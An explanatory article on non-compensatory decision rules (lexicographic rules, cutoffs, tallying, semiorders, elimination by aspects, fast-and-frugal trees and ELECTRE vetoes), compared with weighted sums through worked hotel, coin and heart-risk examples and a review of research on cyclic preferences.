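# Non-compensatory decision rules, and when they beat weighted scoring under noisy evidence

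## What makes a decision rule non-compensatory?

A decision rule is a fixed procedure for using information about several options to choose among them. Familiar rules add up points, as in an exam total, a credit score or a product test with marks for each feature. These rules are compensatory because strength on some points can make up for weakness on another. Under a non-compensatory rule, at least one piece of information can settle the choice regardless of the rest. A passport check works this way, since frequent-flyer status cannot make up for an expired passport. Psychologists, economists and decision analysts have studied both kinds of rule since the 1960s, and they do not all mean the same thing by "non-compensatory".

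Suppose a traveller choosing between two hotels scores each out of ten on three criteria, including price, where a higher score means a lower price.

| Hotel | Cleanliness | Location | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Station | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose a traveller marks two hotels out of 10 for cleanliness, location and price. Cleanliness matters most to her, so she multiplies the marks by 5, 3 and 2 respectively. The Harbour, with marks of 4, 9 and 9, totals 65, and the Station, with 7, 5 and 5, totals 60, so she books the Harbour. If she had first ruled out any hotel with a cleanliness mark below 5, she would have booked the Station. That minimum is non-compensatory because it would rule out the Harbour even if its location and price marks were perfect, which would raise its weighted total to 70.

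The hotels are the options, and cleanliness, location and price are their attributes. The multipliers 5, 3 and 2 are weights, the total is a weighted sum, and the minimum of 5 is a cutoff. An option with marks x₁ to xₖ scores w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ. Şimşek points out in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* that comparing two options requires only the differences between their marks and the signs and relative sizes of the weights. The Harbour's differences from the Station are −3, +4 and +4, and 5 × (−3) + 3 × 4 + 2 × 4 gives the same five-point lead. The weights also set a rate of exchange between attributes, so the traveller will give up one point of cleanliness for one point of location plus one of price.

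### Wanting and predicting

The traveller's choice is a preference. Her weights express what she wants, so there is no correct answer to check them against. Other choices are inferences about a fact. Şimşek gives the example of judging which of two houses will bring the higher return ten years from now, given the location, age, lot size and living space of each. One house will do better, though nobody can observe which yet. The outcome being predicted is called the criterion, and a piece of information that helps to predict it is called a cue. In a preference, the same piece of information is called an attribute. The weights in an inference are estimates of how the world works, usually based on past cases, and later cases can show them to be wrong.

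An inference has a right answer, so we can measure how good a cue is. Cue validity is the proportion of pairs in which the cue points to the right option, counting only pairs where the options differ on that cue. For example, if one house is near a railway station and the other isn't in 100 pairs, and the house near the station brings the higher return in 70 of them, the cue has a validity of 0.7.

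Screening is inference about one case at a time, such as whether a patient will deteriorate. It needs two measures because a screen can miss a real case or raise a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the screen flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. If 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, a screen that flags 40 of them has a sensitivity of 80%. If it also flags 190 of the other 950, its specificity is 80% too, and the nurses will answer 230 alarms to find 40 patients.

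### Process, weights and preference

Psychologists who study how people search for information define the term by process, specifically by when the search stops. In *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, Pachur (2022) defines compensatory strategies as those that take into account all the available attributes and non-compensatory strategies as those that consider only some. The standard example is take-the-best, a prediction rule that starts with the most valid cue, decides on it if the options differ there, and moves to the next cue only if they tie. Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, treat take-the-best, tallying (counting the cues in favour of each option) and hybrids of the two as one sequential process with different stopping rules.

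The process definition does not clearly separate two kinds of early stopping. Someone tallying seven yes/no cues can stop if the first four all favour one option, because the remaining three cannot change the result. Take-the-best stops even when the unread cues would outvote the one it has used, and this is surely what people mean when they call it non-compensatory.

Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage, two researchers on simple decision rules, put the property in the weights instead. Hogarth and Karelaia give their definition: order the weights from largest to smallest, and they are non-compensatory if each one exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones,

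wⱼ > wⱼ₊₁ + wⱼ₊₂ + … + wₖ, for every j from 1 to k − 1.

A set of weights is non-compensatory if each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, and compensatory otherwise. The weights 8, 4, 2, 1 are non-compensatory, because 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1. With yes/no cues, a lead on the top cue is worth 8, and the other three cues together can offset at most 7. A weighted sum with these weights therefore always agrees with a lexicographic rule, which compares options on the most important cue and moves to the next only if they tie. This is true even if someone adds up all four terms rather than stopping at the first cue that differs.

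The traveller's weights narrowly fail the condition, since 5 only equals 3 + 2. Raising the weight on cleanliness to 6 would satisfy it, but the Harbour, the dirtier hotel, would still win by 69 to 67, because marks run to ten and its four-point lead on location is worth twelve points, not three. When every cue is yes or no, the condition on weights guarantees that later cues cannot overturn the first one on which two options differ. It does not guarantee this for attributes with more levels, for which Kohli and Jedidi (2007) work out a stricter condition in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*. Şimşek adds that even where the weights are not steep enough, the first cue on which two options differ may give the same verdict as the full sum, because the later cues happen not to overturn it. In the 51 data sets Şimşek examined, such agreement was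 common but non-compensatory weights were not.

*Noncompensatory Preferences* (Fishburn, 1976) gives a definition that applies to any preferences, whether or not they are based on weights. Preferences are non-compensatory if they depend only on which attributes each option is better on, and not on how much better it is. Formally, let P(x, y) be the set of attributes on which x is better than y. Then whenever P(x, y) = P(z, w) and P(y, x) = P(w, z), the person prefers x to y exactly when she prefers z to w.

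The traveller's weighted sum fails this test. Compare the Harbour with a third hotel, the Park, which has marks of 10, 8 and 8. The Park is ahead on cleanliness and the Harbour on location and price, just as in the contest between the Station and the Harbour. But the Park totals 90 and wins where the Station lost, because its lead on cleanliness is larger. Bouyssou and Vansnick (1986), in *Noncompensatory and generalized noncompensatory preference structures*, later widened Fishburn's definition, which became a standard tool in decision analysis.

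The definition rules out trade-offs between amounts, but it lets weaker attributes combine to outweigh a stronger one. Fishburn notes that structures of this sort allow "compensatory effects". For example, cleanliness may outweigh location alone and price alone, yet lose to the two together.

### Where the definitions part company

The definitions conflict most clearly over tallying. It uses every cue, so it is compensatory by process. Its weights are equal, so no cue outweighs another, which makes it compensatory by weights. But it only counts the attributes on which each option is ahead, so it needs only Fishburn's two lists and is non-compensatory as a preference. *Ordinal aggregation and strict preferences for multi-attributed alternatives* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2002) places simple majority counting and lexicographic choice in one family because both depend only on which attributes favour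 each option.

I'd be wrong to call either usage a mistake.

Tallying is compensatory if the test is whether other marks can offset one bad mark, but not if the test is whether a large lead can make up for several small deficits.

The two formal definitions are useful for different kinds of attributes. When every cue is yes/no, a lead on a cue can have only one size, so every weighted sum passes Fishburn's test whatever its weights, and the test can't distinguish between these rules. Once an attribute has three or more levels, the test can distinguish between rules, but the condition on weights no longer guarantees that a rule is non-compensatory.

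With three levels, majority counting can also produce cycles. Suppose hotels A, B and C have the marks (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on cleanliness, location and price. A beats B on cleanliness and price, B beats C on cleanliness and location, and C beats A on location and price. A traveller who counts majorities therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Fishburn proved that if non-compensatory preferences rank all the options consistently, ties allowed, and every attribute has at least three levels, each better than the next, then the preferences must be lexicographic.

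A rule that sets cutoffs on two or more attributes and accepts only options that pass them all is a clear case of non-compensation, yet it fails Fishburn's definition. Suppose two hotels differ only on cleanliness, one above the cutoff and one below. If both pass on location, the rule favours the cleaner hotel. If both fail on location, it rejects both and ranks neither above the other. Fishburn counts an attribute as favouring an option only if it does so whatever the other attributes are, so under this rule the lists of attributes favouring each option are always empty and cannot account for any choice.

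In the table, "yes" means that the rule is non-compensatory in the sense at the head of the column.

| Rule | Process: can stop before reading every cue | Weights: each exceeds the sum of those below it | Preference: only which attributes favour each option counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with weights 5, 3, 2 | no | no | only if every attribute is yes/no |
| Tallying | no | no | yes |
| Lexicographic rule | yes | yes, when written as weights on yes/no cues | yes |
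| Cutoffs on several attributes | yes | has no weights | no |

In the plain sense, a decision rule is non-compensatory if at least one cue can settle the choice regardless of the others. By this definition, lexicographic rules and cutoffs are non-compensatory, while tallying and ordinary weighted sums are compensatory. Most people would classify them this way, and the term is best read in this sense when it has no qualifier. A measure of how compensatory a rule is would also be useful. *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM* (multi-criteria decision making) presents four variants of Fishburn's definition, apparently to provide such a measure, but its reviewer judged that it fell far short of that goal.

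### How the idea developed

The definitions differ partly because they have different origins. Clyde Coombs, a mathematical psychologist at the University of Michigan, wanted to measure preference without assuming that people have numerical values in their heads. Tversky (1992), in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, describes the approach as "purely ordinal", meaning that it starts from which of two things ranks higher. Coombs set it out in *A Theory of Data* (1964). Fishburn later listed the book among the works showing that non-compensatory models can guide or describe real decisions. Robyn Dawes, who like Amos Tversky was a student of Coombs, also wrote in 1964 about selecting people on several criteria, where a candidate may have to meet the cutoff on every criterion or on only one.

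In 1970 Einhorn expressed the conjunctive rule (pass every cutoff) and the disjunctive rule (pass at least one) as formulas that he could fit to data. They fitted certain decisions better than a linear model did. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, credits Einhorn with showing that multiple cutoffs suit decisions in which a false positive has serious consequences. Ogilvie also reports that linear models approximated judgment well in many different settings and that evidence for non-linear strategies was otherwise rare.

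Tversky followed in 1972 with elimination by aspects, in which the chooser drops the options that lack a chosen feature and repeats with another feature until one option is left. The reference entry *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveller who rules out every hotel with fewer than three stars, then narrows the rest by walking distance from the beach, then by guest reviews. Fishburn surveyed lexicographic rules in 1974, two years before he published his general definition. This work all concerned preference or described how people judge. The condition on weights came in 1999, from research into why simple rules predict facts so well.

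### Where noise gets in

The hotel marks and weights above were exact. Real ones are not, and error can enter a decision at four points.

Noise can come from the outcome itself. Of two patients with the same readings, one may deteriorate and the other recover. No rule that uses only those readings can tell them apart, so this error limits the accuracy of every rule and reduces the differences between them. Once Hogarth and Karelaia allowed for error, take-the-best predicted little better than a naive rule that picks an option if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one, and otherwise guesses.

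The estimated weights and the order of the cues can also be wrong. Both usually come from past cases, and Hogarth and Karelaia note that regression, the usual way of estimating weights, gives very unstable estimates when there are few cases. A lexicographic rule needs only the order of the cues, but that order comes from the same few cases. Tallying needs only the direction in which each cue points.

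The scores themselves may be wrong. If the Harbour deserves 5 for cleanliness but the traveller marks it 4, it loses five points in the weighted sum and still beats the Station, but the cutoff rejects it. If it deserves 2 and she marks it 4, the cutoff rejects it either way, but the weighted sum makes it the winner when it should have lost by 55 to 60. A small error can change the cutoff's result when the true score is near the line but not when it is far from it, whereas every error changes the weighted sum.

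Noise can enter, lastly, through the stated values, though this matters only for preference. If the traveller had given cleanliness a weight of 7 instead of 5, the Station would have won by 74 to 73, and few people could say with confidence which weight is theirs. Their answer also depends on how they are asked. Kohli and Jedidi cite experiments by Tversky and colleagues on public policies, job applicants and benefit plans, in which people either chose between two options or did a matching task, where they named the value that would make the two equally good. Choice was more lexicographic than matching. The same person can therefore seem to care more about the top attribute when choosing than when matching, and since a preference has no criterion, no later outcome will show which set of weights was right.

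## How does each of the main rules reach a choice?

One table of marks can show how most of the rules work. The traveller now chooses among four new hotels, again marked out of ten. She divides her earlier weights by ten, to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so that the totals are also out of ten.

| Hotel | Cleanliness (0.5) | Location (0.3) | Price (0.2) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6.2 |
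| B | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.3 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 3 | 6.4 |
| D | 4 | 10 | 10 | 7.0 |

B has the highest weighted sum, 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.4 = 7.3. It has no low marks, though it is not the cleanest, best placed or cheapest hotel.

The lexicographic rule needs only an order of importance. She ranks cleanliness first, and hotel A has the only 9 for it, so she books A without seeing its 3 for location. A has the lowest total of the four hotels.

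A conjunctive rule with a cutoff of 5 on every attribute passes only B, since A fails on location and price, C on price and D on cleanliness. A disjunctive rule with a cutoff of 9 passes A for its cleanliness and D for its location and price. Neither rule always selects exactly one hotel. With conjunctive cutoffs of 4, both B and D pass, and with cutoffs of 8, no hotel does. The traveller then needs another rule to choose between the hotels that pass, or lower cutoffs if none do.

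Elimination by aspects avoids rejecting every option. In its simplest, deterministic version, the chooser applies one cutoff at a time in a fixed order and stops when one option is left. Suppose she requires at least 8 on cleanliness, then at least 5 on location. The first cutoff eliminates B and D, the second eliminates A, and C remains. She never checks price, where C scores 3. A conjunctive rule that also required at least 5 on price would have rejected all four hotels. The order of the cutoffs matters too. If she starts with price, B and D remain, and the other cutoffs can't separate them because neither scores 8 on cleanliness and both score at least 5 on location.

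Tallying selects D, which beats each of the other hotels on two of the three attributes. So every hotel in the table wins under some rule, even though every rule that ranks the attributes puts cleanliness first.

Psychologists use such disagreements to find out which rule a person follows. *Measurements of Rationality* pairs options such as 90:20:40, 50:50:50 and 70:30:60 against each other. Someone who looks only at the first attribute will take 90:20:40, someone who wants no low marks will take 50:50:50, and someone who adds up the marks will take 70:30:60. The test uses the same marks in every order, so it works whichever attribute the person cares about most.

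### Ignoring small differences

Under the plain lexicographic rule, a 9 for cleanliness beats an 8 as decisively as it beats a 2, which is hard to defend if the marks are rough. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who prefers the brighter of two applicants but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. The employer treats scores within three points of each other as equal and chooses between those applicants by experience. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder and thought it especially appealing when information on the main attribute is noisy.

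The rule extends to any number of attributes, each with its own tolerance. In the version that *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) uses, the chooser takes the attributes in order of importance and decides on the first difference larger than the tolerance. If no difference is large enough, she picks at random.

Suppose the traveller allows a tolerance of 1 on cleanliness and uses location as the tie-breaker.

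- A against B: the cleanliness marks are 9 and 7, a gap of 2, so A wins.
- B against C: the marks are 7 and 8, too close to count. B wins on location, 8 to 6.
- C against A: the marks are 8 and 9, again too close. C wins on location, 6 to 3.

She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. D loses to all three on cleanliness. Her tolerance for small differences causes the cycle. She treats 9 as equal to 8 and 8 as equal to 7, but 9 as better than 7, because the small differences she ignores add up to one she doesn't.

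She can avoid the circle by comparing all the hotels at once. If she keeps every hotel within one point of the cleanest and then chooses by location, A and C survive and C wins. But her choice then depends on hotels she does not book. If A is full, C is the cleanest hotel left and B is within one point of it, so both survive and she books B for its location.

### Do people choose in circles?

Tversky tested whether real choices ever form such cycles. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, and the expected winnings rose from $1.46 to $1.83. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, so that neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. Someone using a semiorder should then choose the bigger prize when the gambles are neighbours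 and the better chance when they are far apart.

Eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates showed this pattern in a preliminary session, and Tversky then tested those eight on every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One of them chose the gamble with the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time.

People don't always make the same choice when offered the same options, so Tversky defined a preference as whatever someone chooses more than half the time. If a person usually picks x over y and y over z, she should usually pick x over z. Six of the eight violated this condition, and for five of them the violation was statistically significant at the 5% level. The pattern depended on how the gambles were spaced. Of 36 other students, 13 showed it in a short session with the original set, but only six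 did when Tversky doubled the steps in the chance of winning.

His other experiment had students choose between college applicants with marks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen of 36 students passed the preliminary session. In the main session, 31% of their triples of choices were circular, compared with the 20% Tversky expected from people with consistent but wavering preferences. None of them had noticed the circularity. When one saw his own record, he said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." After Tversky explained the semiorder to him, he called it a reasonable way to choose and said he had probably made some decisions that way.

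Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had applied the wrong reference distribution, and in their reanalysis only one of the violations was still significant. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to another weakness in his analysis, which did not allow participants to have different true orders of preference.

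A deeper objection is that the majority condition may be the wrong test. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a professor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days. On any one day her ranking of the three meeting places is consistent, yet over a term she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three.

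What shifting but consistent preferences cannot do is break a different condition, the triangle inequality:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

Whenever someone prefers x to y and y to z at the same moment, she must also prefer x to z. So if we add how often she prefers x to y and how often she prefers y to z, then subtract how often she prefers x to z, the result can't exceed 1. The professor just meets this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Tversky's participant violates it. He chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.25 one 45% of the time, the $4.25 gamble over the $4.00 one 85% of the time, and the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one 15% of the time, which gives 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15.

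With only 20 choices per pair, an excess that large can be luck. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all eight participants, one violated the triangle inequality significantly and another was borderline. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. One student violated the inequality in two of the sets. Two significant results in 54 tests is fewer than a 5% error rate alone would produce.

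The latest full review partly supports Tversky's finding of cycles, but not his explanation of them. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed his data and four later replications, covering 116 people in all. For 41 of them, the evidence strongly favoured a model in which choices break the majority condition. There were no data for another 26, all screened out at the start of the older studies. The screening also predicted later choices. Among people whose early choices pointed to cycles, 20 of 29 went on to show them by this measure, against 5 of 31 of the rest. Regenwetter and colleagues' complaint that Tversky picked his participants therefore carries less weight than it seems to.

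A compensatory model nevertheless fit 31 of these 41 people better, a semiorder-type threshold rule fit four better, and the comparison was inconclusive for six. The participant with the 15% rate shows why the compensatory model usually fit better. When the gambles were one, two, three and four steps apart, he took the bigger prize 81%, 65%, 43% and 15% of the time. A semiorder predicts a sudden switch once the difference exceeds the tolerance, but his choices changed gradually.

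Tversky himself proved that a compensatory rule can produce cycles. Suppose a person compares two options attribute by attribute, gives each difference a value and adds up the values. With three or more attributes, her preferences are free of cycles only if the value of every difference is strictly proportional to its size, which makes her rule a weighted sum. Someone who gives a wide gap in the chance of winning more than its proportional value can therefore have cyclic preferences even though she uses all the information.

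Other evidence suggests that few people use semiorders. Birnbaum (2010) tested whether two changes, each too small to alter a choice, could alter it together. A semiorder rules this out, because each difference is still below the tolerance. In his four studies, most people combined attributes, and very few showed the cycles predicted by the priority heuristic, a close relative of the semiorder. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave 20 language models Tversky's gambles and similar ones, and counted 222 circular triples in the semiorder's direction and 108 in the opposite direction.

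I think a minority of people do choose in circles when someone designs the options to cause it, and that most of them are still trading the prize off against the chance of winning it. Anyone who adopts the semiorder as a procedure, as the employer in Tversky's example does, will still run into cycles, whether or not people use it naturally.

### Elimination by aspects as a theory of chance

The fixed-order version of elimination by aspects simplifies Tversky's 1972 theory, which uses a random order and predicts how often a person will choose each option. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, such as a sea view or a price under $100. At each step the chooser draws an aspect with probability proportional to its weight and eliminates the options that lack it. Aspects shared by all the remaining options, or by none, do not affect the choice.

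With two options, only the aspects that distinguish them matter:

P(x from {x, y}) = w(x, not y) / [w(x, not y) + w(y, not x)],

where w(x, not y) is the total weight of the aspects that x has and y lacks. For a larger set S the formula refers back to itself:

P(x from S) = Σ (wₖ / W) × P(x from Sₖ).

The sum runs over the aspects k that x has and at least one other option in S lacks. W is the total weight of the aspects that some but not all options in S have. Sₖ is the set of options that survive when the chooser draws aspect k. If x is the only survivor, P(x from Sₖ) is 1.

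The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give an example with three cars. The Lexus and the Infiniti share quality and style features with a total weight of 13 that the Focus lacks. The Infiniti also has a feature of its own with a weight of 2, the Lexus has one with a weight of 1, and the Focus has economy features with a weight of 12. When only the Infiniti and the Focus are on offer, their weights total 15 and 12, so the Infiniti's share is 15/27, or 56%, and the Focus has the other 44%.

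With the Lexus added, the distinguishing weights total 28. The buyer draws an economy feature with probability 12/28 and takes the Focus, so its share is 43%. With probability 13/28 she draws a feature that the two luxury cars share, which eliminates the Focus, and she then chooses the Infiniti over the Lexus two times in three. Adding the 2/28 chance that she draws the Infiniti's own feature gives the Infiniti 38%, and the Lexus has 19%. The Lexus takes nearly all of its share from the Infiniti and less than two points from the Focus.

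A model that gives each car a fixed strength cannot do this. Strengths of 15, 14 and 12 for the Infiniti, the Lexus and the Focus reproduce how each luxury car does against the Focus alone, but the Focus's share would fall from 44% against the Infiniti to 29% with all three on offer. Elimination by aspects reduces to a fixed-strength model only when no two options share an aspect. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* describes a related rule, the "attribute rule", with the same property. The chooser draws a single attribute at random by weight, then picks among the options that have it, again at random by weight.

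The near-duplicate problem goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) works out his example, in which a buyer slightly prefers a Beethoven symphony to a Debussy suite. If the shop stocks two almost identical recordings of the symphony, she will buy each about a quarter of the time and the Debussy just under half the time. She would therefore buy the Debussy more often than either Beethoven recording, even though she would buy it less often if the shop stocked only one of them.

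Kohli and Jedidi also prove that the theory is equivalent to a lexicographic rule with a random order of aspects. The chooser ranks the aspects by their random utilities and then applies them one after another. This fits Tversky's view that "the choice mechanism at any given moment in time is entirely deterministic" and that only the state of mind varies. The result also bears on the dispute about cycles, because any fixed order of aspects ranks the options consistently, so choices made this way always satisfy the triangle inequality. If people do violate it, that is evidence against both elimination by aspects and the weighted sum.

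### One question at a time

Take-the-best applies the lexicographic rule to predictions. It goes through the cues in order of validity, and guesses if they run out.

Suppose someone wants to know which of two houses will bring the higher return. Her cues, in order of validity, are being near a station, having more than 100 square metres of living space, and being less than 30 years old. Both houses are near a station, so she compares their living space. Only one has more than 100 square metres, so she picks it without checking age.

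Fast-and-frugal trees classify one case at a time. Every question has an exit, meaning an answer that settles the matter at once, and the last question has two. A tree with m questions therefore has m + 1 exits. Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, give a tree with three questions and four exits for judging whether a patient is at high risk of heart disease:

1. Does a thallium scan, which shows how well blood reaches the heart, reveal a defect? If so, the patient is high-risk.
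2. If not, does the patient have chest pain of any of three types? If so, the patient is low-risk. This looks odd, but the tree follows the pattern in past cases and not a doctor's intuition.
3. If there is no chest pain, does an X-ray technique colour any major blood vessels? If so, the patient is high-risk, and otherwise low-risk.

For example, a 65-year-old woman might have a normal scan, atypical angina and one coloured vessel. The tree classifies her as low risk after two questions. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, gives her a 70.7% chance of heart disease and so classifies her as high risk. The coloured vessel raises her score in the regression, but the tree classifies her without checking it.

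For a given order of questions, the designer must also choose which answer leads to the exit at each question before the last, so three questions allow four possible trees. These choices set the balance between sensitivity and specificity, because an exit to "high risk" lets one bad sign flag a patient and an exit to "low risk" lets one good sign clear her.

A tree is also a lexicographic rule. In the heart tree, a defect on the scan, no chest pain and a coloured vessel can each be coded as 1, and the opposite answers as 0. The tree then flags exactly those patients who rank above the profile 0, 1, 0 in a lexicographic comparison. A patient with 1, 0, 0 is ahead on the scan, and one with 0, 1, 1 is ahead on the vessels, so the tree flags both. A patient with 0, 0, 1 is behind on chest pain, so the tree clears her.

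### Passing every check

If every question in a tree has an exit to the alarm, a single bad answer raises it. This is the conjunctive rule, since "accept only if every check passes" and "raise the alarm if any check fails" are equivalent. In the hotel table, the conjunctive rule with cutoffs of 5 accepts B, and an alarm that goes off at any mark below 5 sounds for A, C and D. The same rule can therefore be conjunctive about acceptance and disjunctive about alarms, so people may call it by either name.

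The order of the checks affects how soon such a rule reaches a decision, but not what it decides. Adding a check can never remove an alarm, so it cannot lower sensitivity or raise specificity.

Vetoes work similarly, but apply to pairs of options. Bernard Roy and his colleagues at the consultancy SEMA devised the ELECTRE methods in the mid-1960s, after a team there had run into problems with weighted sums. Under ELECTRE, one option outranks another if the attributes on which it is at least as good carry enough of the total weight, and if it does not trail on any attribute by as much as a set amount, called the veto threshold.

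In this example, one hotel outranks another if the attributes in its favour carry at least half the weight, unless a veto applies because it trails by five points or more on any attribute. By weight alone, A, B and D each outrank all their rivals. A does so because it is the cleanest, and cleanliness carries half the weight. B and D do so because they beat each rival either on cleanliness or on both location and price, which carry the other half. With the vetoes applied, A no longer outranks B or D, because it trails them on location by five and seven points. D no longer outranks A, because it trails A by five points on cleanliness. B never trails by more than three points on any attribute, so it is the only hotel that still outranks all the others.

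Unlike a cutoff, a veto depends on which options are being compared. D's 4 for cleanliness fails a cutoff of 5 regardless of the other hotels, but it triggers the veto only against A. The main argument for vetoes is that nobody can confidently trade some values off against each other.

### Screening first, then weighing

A cutoff often leaves several options, and a weighted sum can then choose among them. If the traveller first rules out any hotel with less than 5 for cleanliness, she drops D, and B has the highest weighted sum of the other three, at 7.3. If she requires at least 8, she also drops B, and C beats A by 6.4 to 6.2.

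In general, this two-stage procedure picks the weighted-sum winner if that option survives the screen, and otherwise picks the best of the survivors. A screen therefore can never improve the choice as measured by the weighted sum, and in the example a cutoff of 8 lowers the chosen option's score by 0.9 points. One reason to screen anyway is to save effort, since the traveller reads eight marks instead of twelve. Another is that the weights may not express everything she wants. If she would not sleep in a dirty room at any price, a weight of 0.5 on cleanliness penalizes the lowest marks too little, and the screen corrects this.

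The order of the stages matters if she checks only the winner. With a cutoff of 8, screening first gives her C, but weighing first gives B, which fails the check and leaves her with no hotel. She would then have to go down the ranking past D to reach C. C passes with exactly 8, so if its true mark is 7, the screen should have left only A.

Choosers can also divide the options into groups, find the best option in each, and then compare the winners. Hauser's *Agendas and Consumer Choice* studies staged choices such as this one. With a weighted sum, the grouping cannot change the result, because the best hotel overall is also the best in its group. With the semiorder, the grouping can determine the result. If the traveller first compares A with B, A wins but then loses to C, whereas if she first compares B with C, B wins but then loses to A.

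## When must a lexicographic rule agree with a weighted sum?

In the table of four hotels, the lexicographic rule chose A, the hotel with the lowest weighted sum. With some other weights or kinds of cue, the two rules always agree, and in many more cases they usually do. To find those cases, it helps to leave noise aside and assume that the weighted sum always gives the right answer, that every reading is correct, and that the person using the lexicographic rule knows how the cues rank by weight.

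### Why later cues cannot overturn the first

Martignon and Hoffrage's result, that the two rules always agree when the cues are yes/no and the weights are non-compensatory, takes only a few lines to prove. Code each cue as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and list the cues from the largest weight to the smallest. Let cue j be the first on which options A and B differ, and suppose that A has it. The cues before j add nothing to the gap between the two scores, and cue j adds wⱼ in A's favour. On each later cue, the most that B can win back is that cue's whole weight. So

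A's score − B's score ≥ wⱼ − (wⱼ₊₁ + … + wₖ).

Non-compensatory weights make the right-hand side positive for any cue j, so the option that the lexicographic rule picks also has the higher weighted sum.

A lexicographic rule and a weighted sum agree on every pair only if no weight is smaller than the sum of the weights below it. If one weight is smaller than that sum, they disagree when option A has only that cue and option B has all the cues below it and no others. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, for example, the lexicographic rule prefers (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 1), but the weighted sums are 4 and 5.

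The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 are the place values of a binary number, so the profile 1011 scores eleven. The larger of two numbers of the same length is the one with the larger digit at the first place where they differ, which is how a lexicographic rule chooses. Whole marks from 0 to 10 need the place values of base eleven, so three attributes would have weights of 121, 11 and 1. Under those weights, a hotel with marks of 8, 0 and 0 beats one with 7, 10 and 10, by 968 to 967. Few travellers have preferences like that. If marks can take any value, no fixed weights will always agree with the lexicographic rule, because the lead on the top cue can be so small that a large lead on a later cue outweighs it.

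### Knowing only the order of the weights

The simplest case of agreement without steep weights is dominance, where one option is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. No cue counts against that option, so it has the highest weighted sum whatever the sizes of the weights. The chooser only needs to know which direction is good on each cue. Tallying also picks the dominant option, as does a lexicographic rule that takes the cues in the wrong order.

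Someone who also knows the order of the weights can settle many more pairs. Şimşek illustrates this with two piles of US coins. The first has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and the second has 3, 5 and 1. The first pile does not dominate, because the second has more fifty-cent coins. But if we count the coins from the most valuable kind down, the first pile's running total is always higher, at 6, 10 and 12 against 3, 8 and 9.

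| Coins counted so far | First pile | Second pile | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dollar | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| One-dollar and fifty-cent | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| All | 12 | 9 | 3 |

This is cumulative dominance, in which one option's running total is never behind the other's and is ahead at least once. A visitor who knows only that a dollar is worth more than fifty cents, and fifty cents more than ten, can be sure the first pile is worth more. She can match each coin in the second pile with a different coin in the first that is worth at least as much, and the first pile has three coins left over.

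The algebra does the same thing. Write Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ for the differences on the three cues, and S₁, S₂ and S₃ for their running totals. Then

w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ = (w₁ − w₂)S₁ + (w₂ − w₃)S₂ + w₃S₃.

On the right side of the equation, Δ₂ appears in both S₂ and S₃, so its total weight is (w₂ − w₃) + w₃ = w₂, the same as on the left. If the weights get smaller down the list, every multiplier on the right is positive, so the sum is positive whenever the running totals never fall below zero and rise above it at least once. For the coins, the sum is 50 × 3 + 40 × 2 + 10 × 3 = 260 cents, the difference between $8.20 and $5.60.

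A lexicographic rule always picks the cumulatively dominant option, because the first nonzero running total equals the first nonzero difference between the options. Tallying uses only the last running total, so it either picks the same option or ties.

The order of the weights can settle a comparison only if one option cumulatively dominates the other. Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice*, give a short proof of this result, which they credit to Kirkwood and Sarin (1985). If an option has a lower total than its rival over the first r attributes, it loses when those attributes share all the weight equally and the rest get none. These weights are still in the right order, since none is larger than the one before it.

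Neither hotel B nor hotel D from the earlier table cumulatively dominates the other. B's marks are 7, 8 and 7, giving running totals of 7, 15 and 22, while D's are 4, 10 and 10, giving 4, 14 and 24. B leads on cleanliness and is still ahead when location is added, but trails once price is included. The traveller's own weights favour B by 7.3 to 7.0, while equal weights would favour D. Both sets of weights are consistent with her ranking of the attributes, so she can't choose between the two hotels until she decides how much more cleanliness matters to her.

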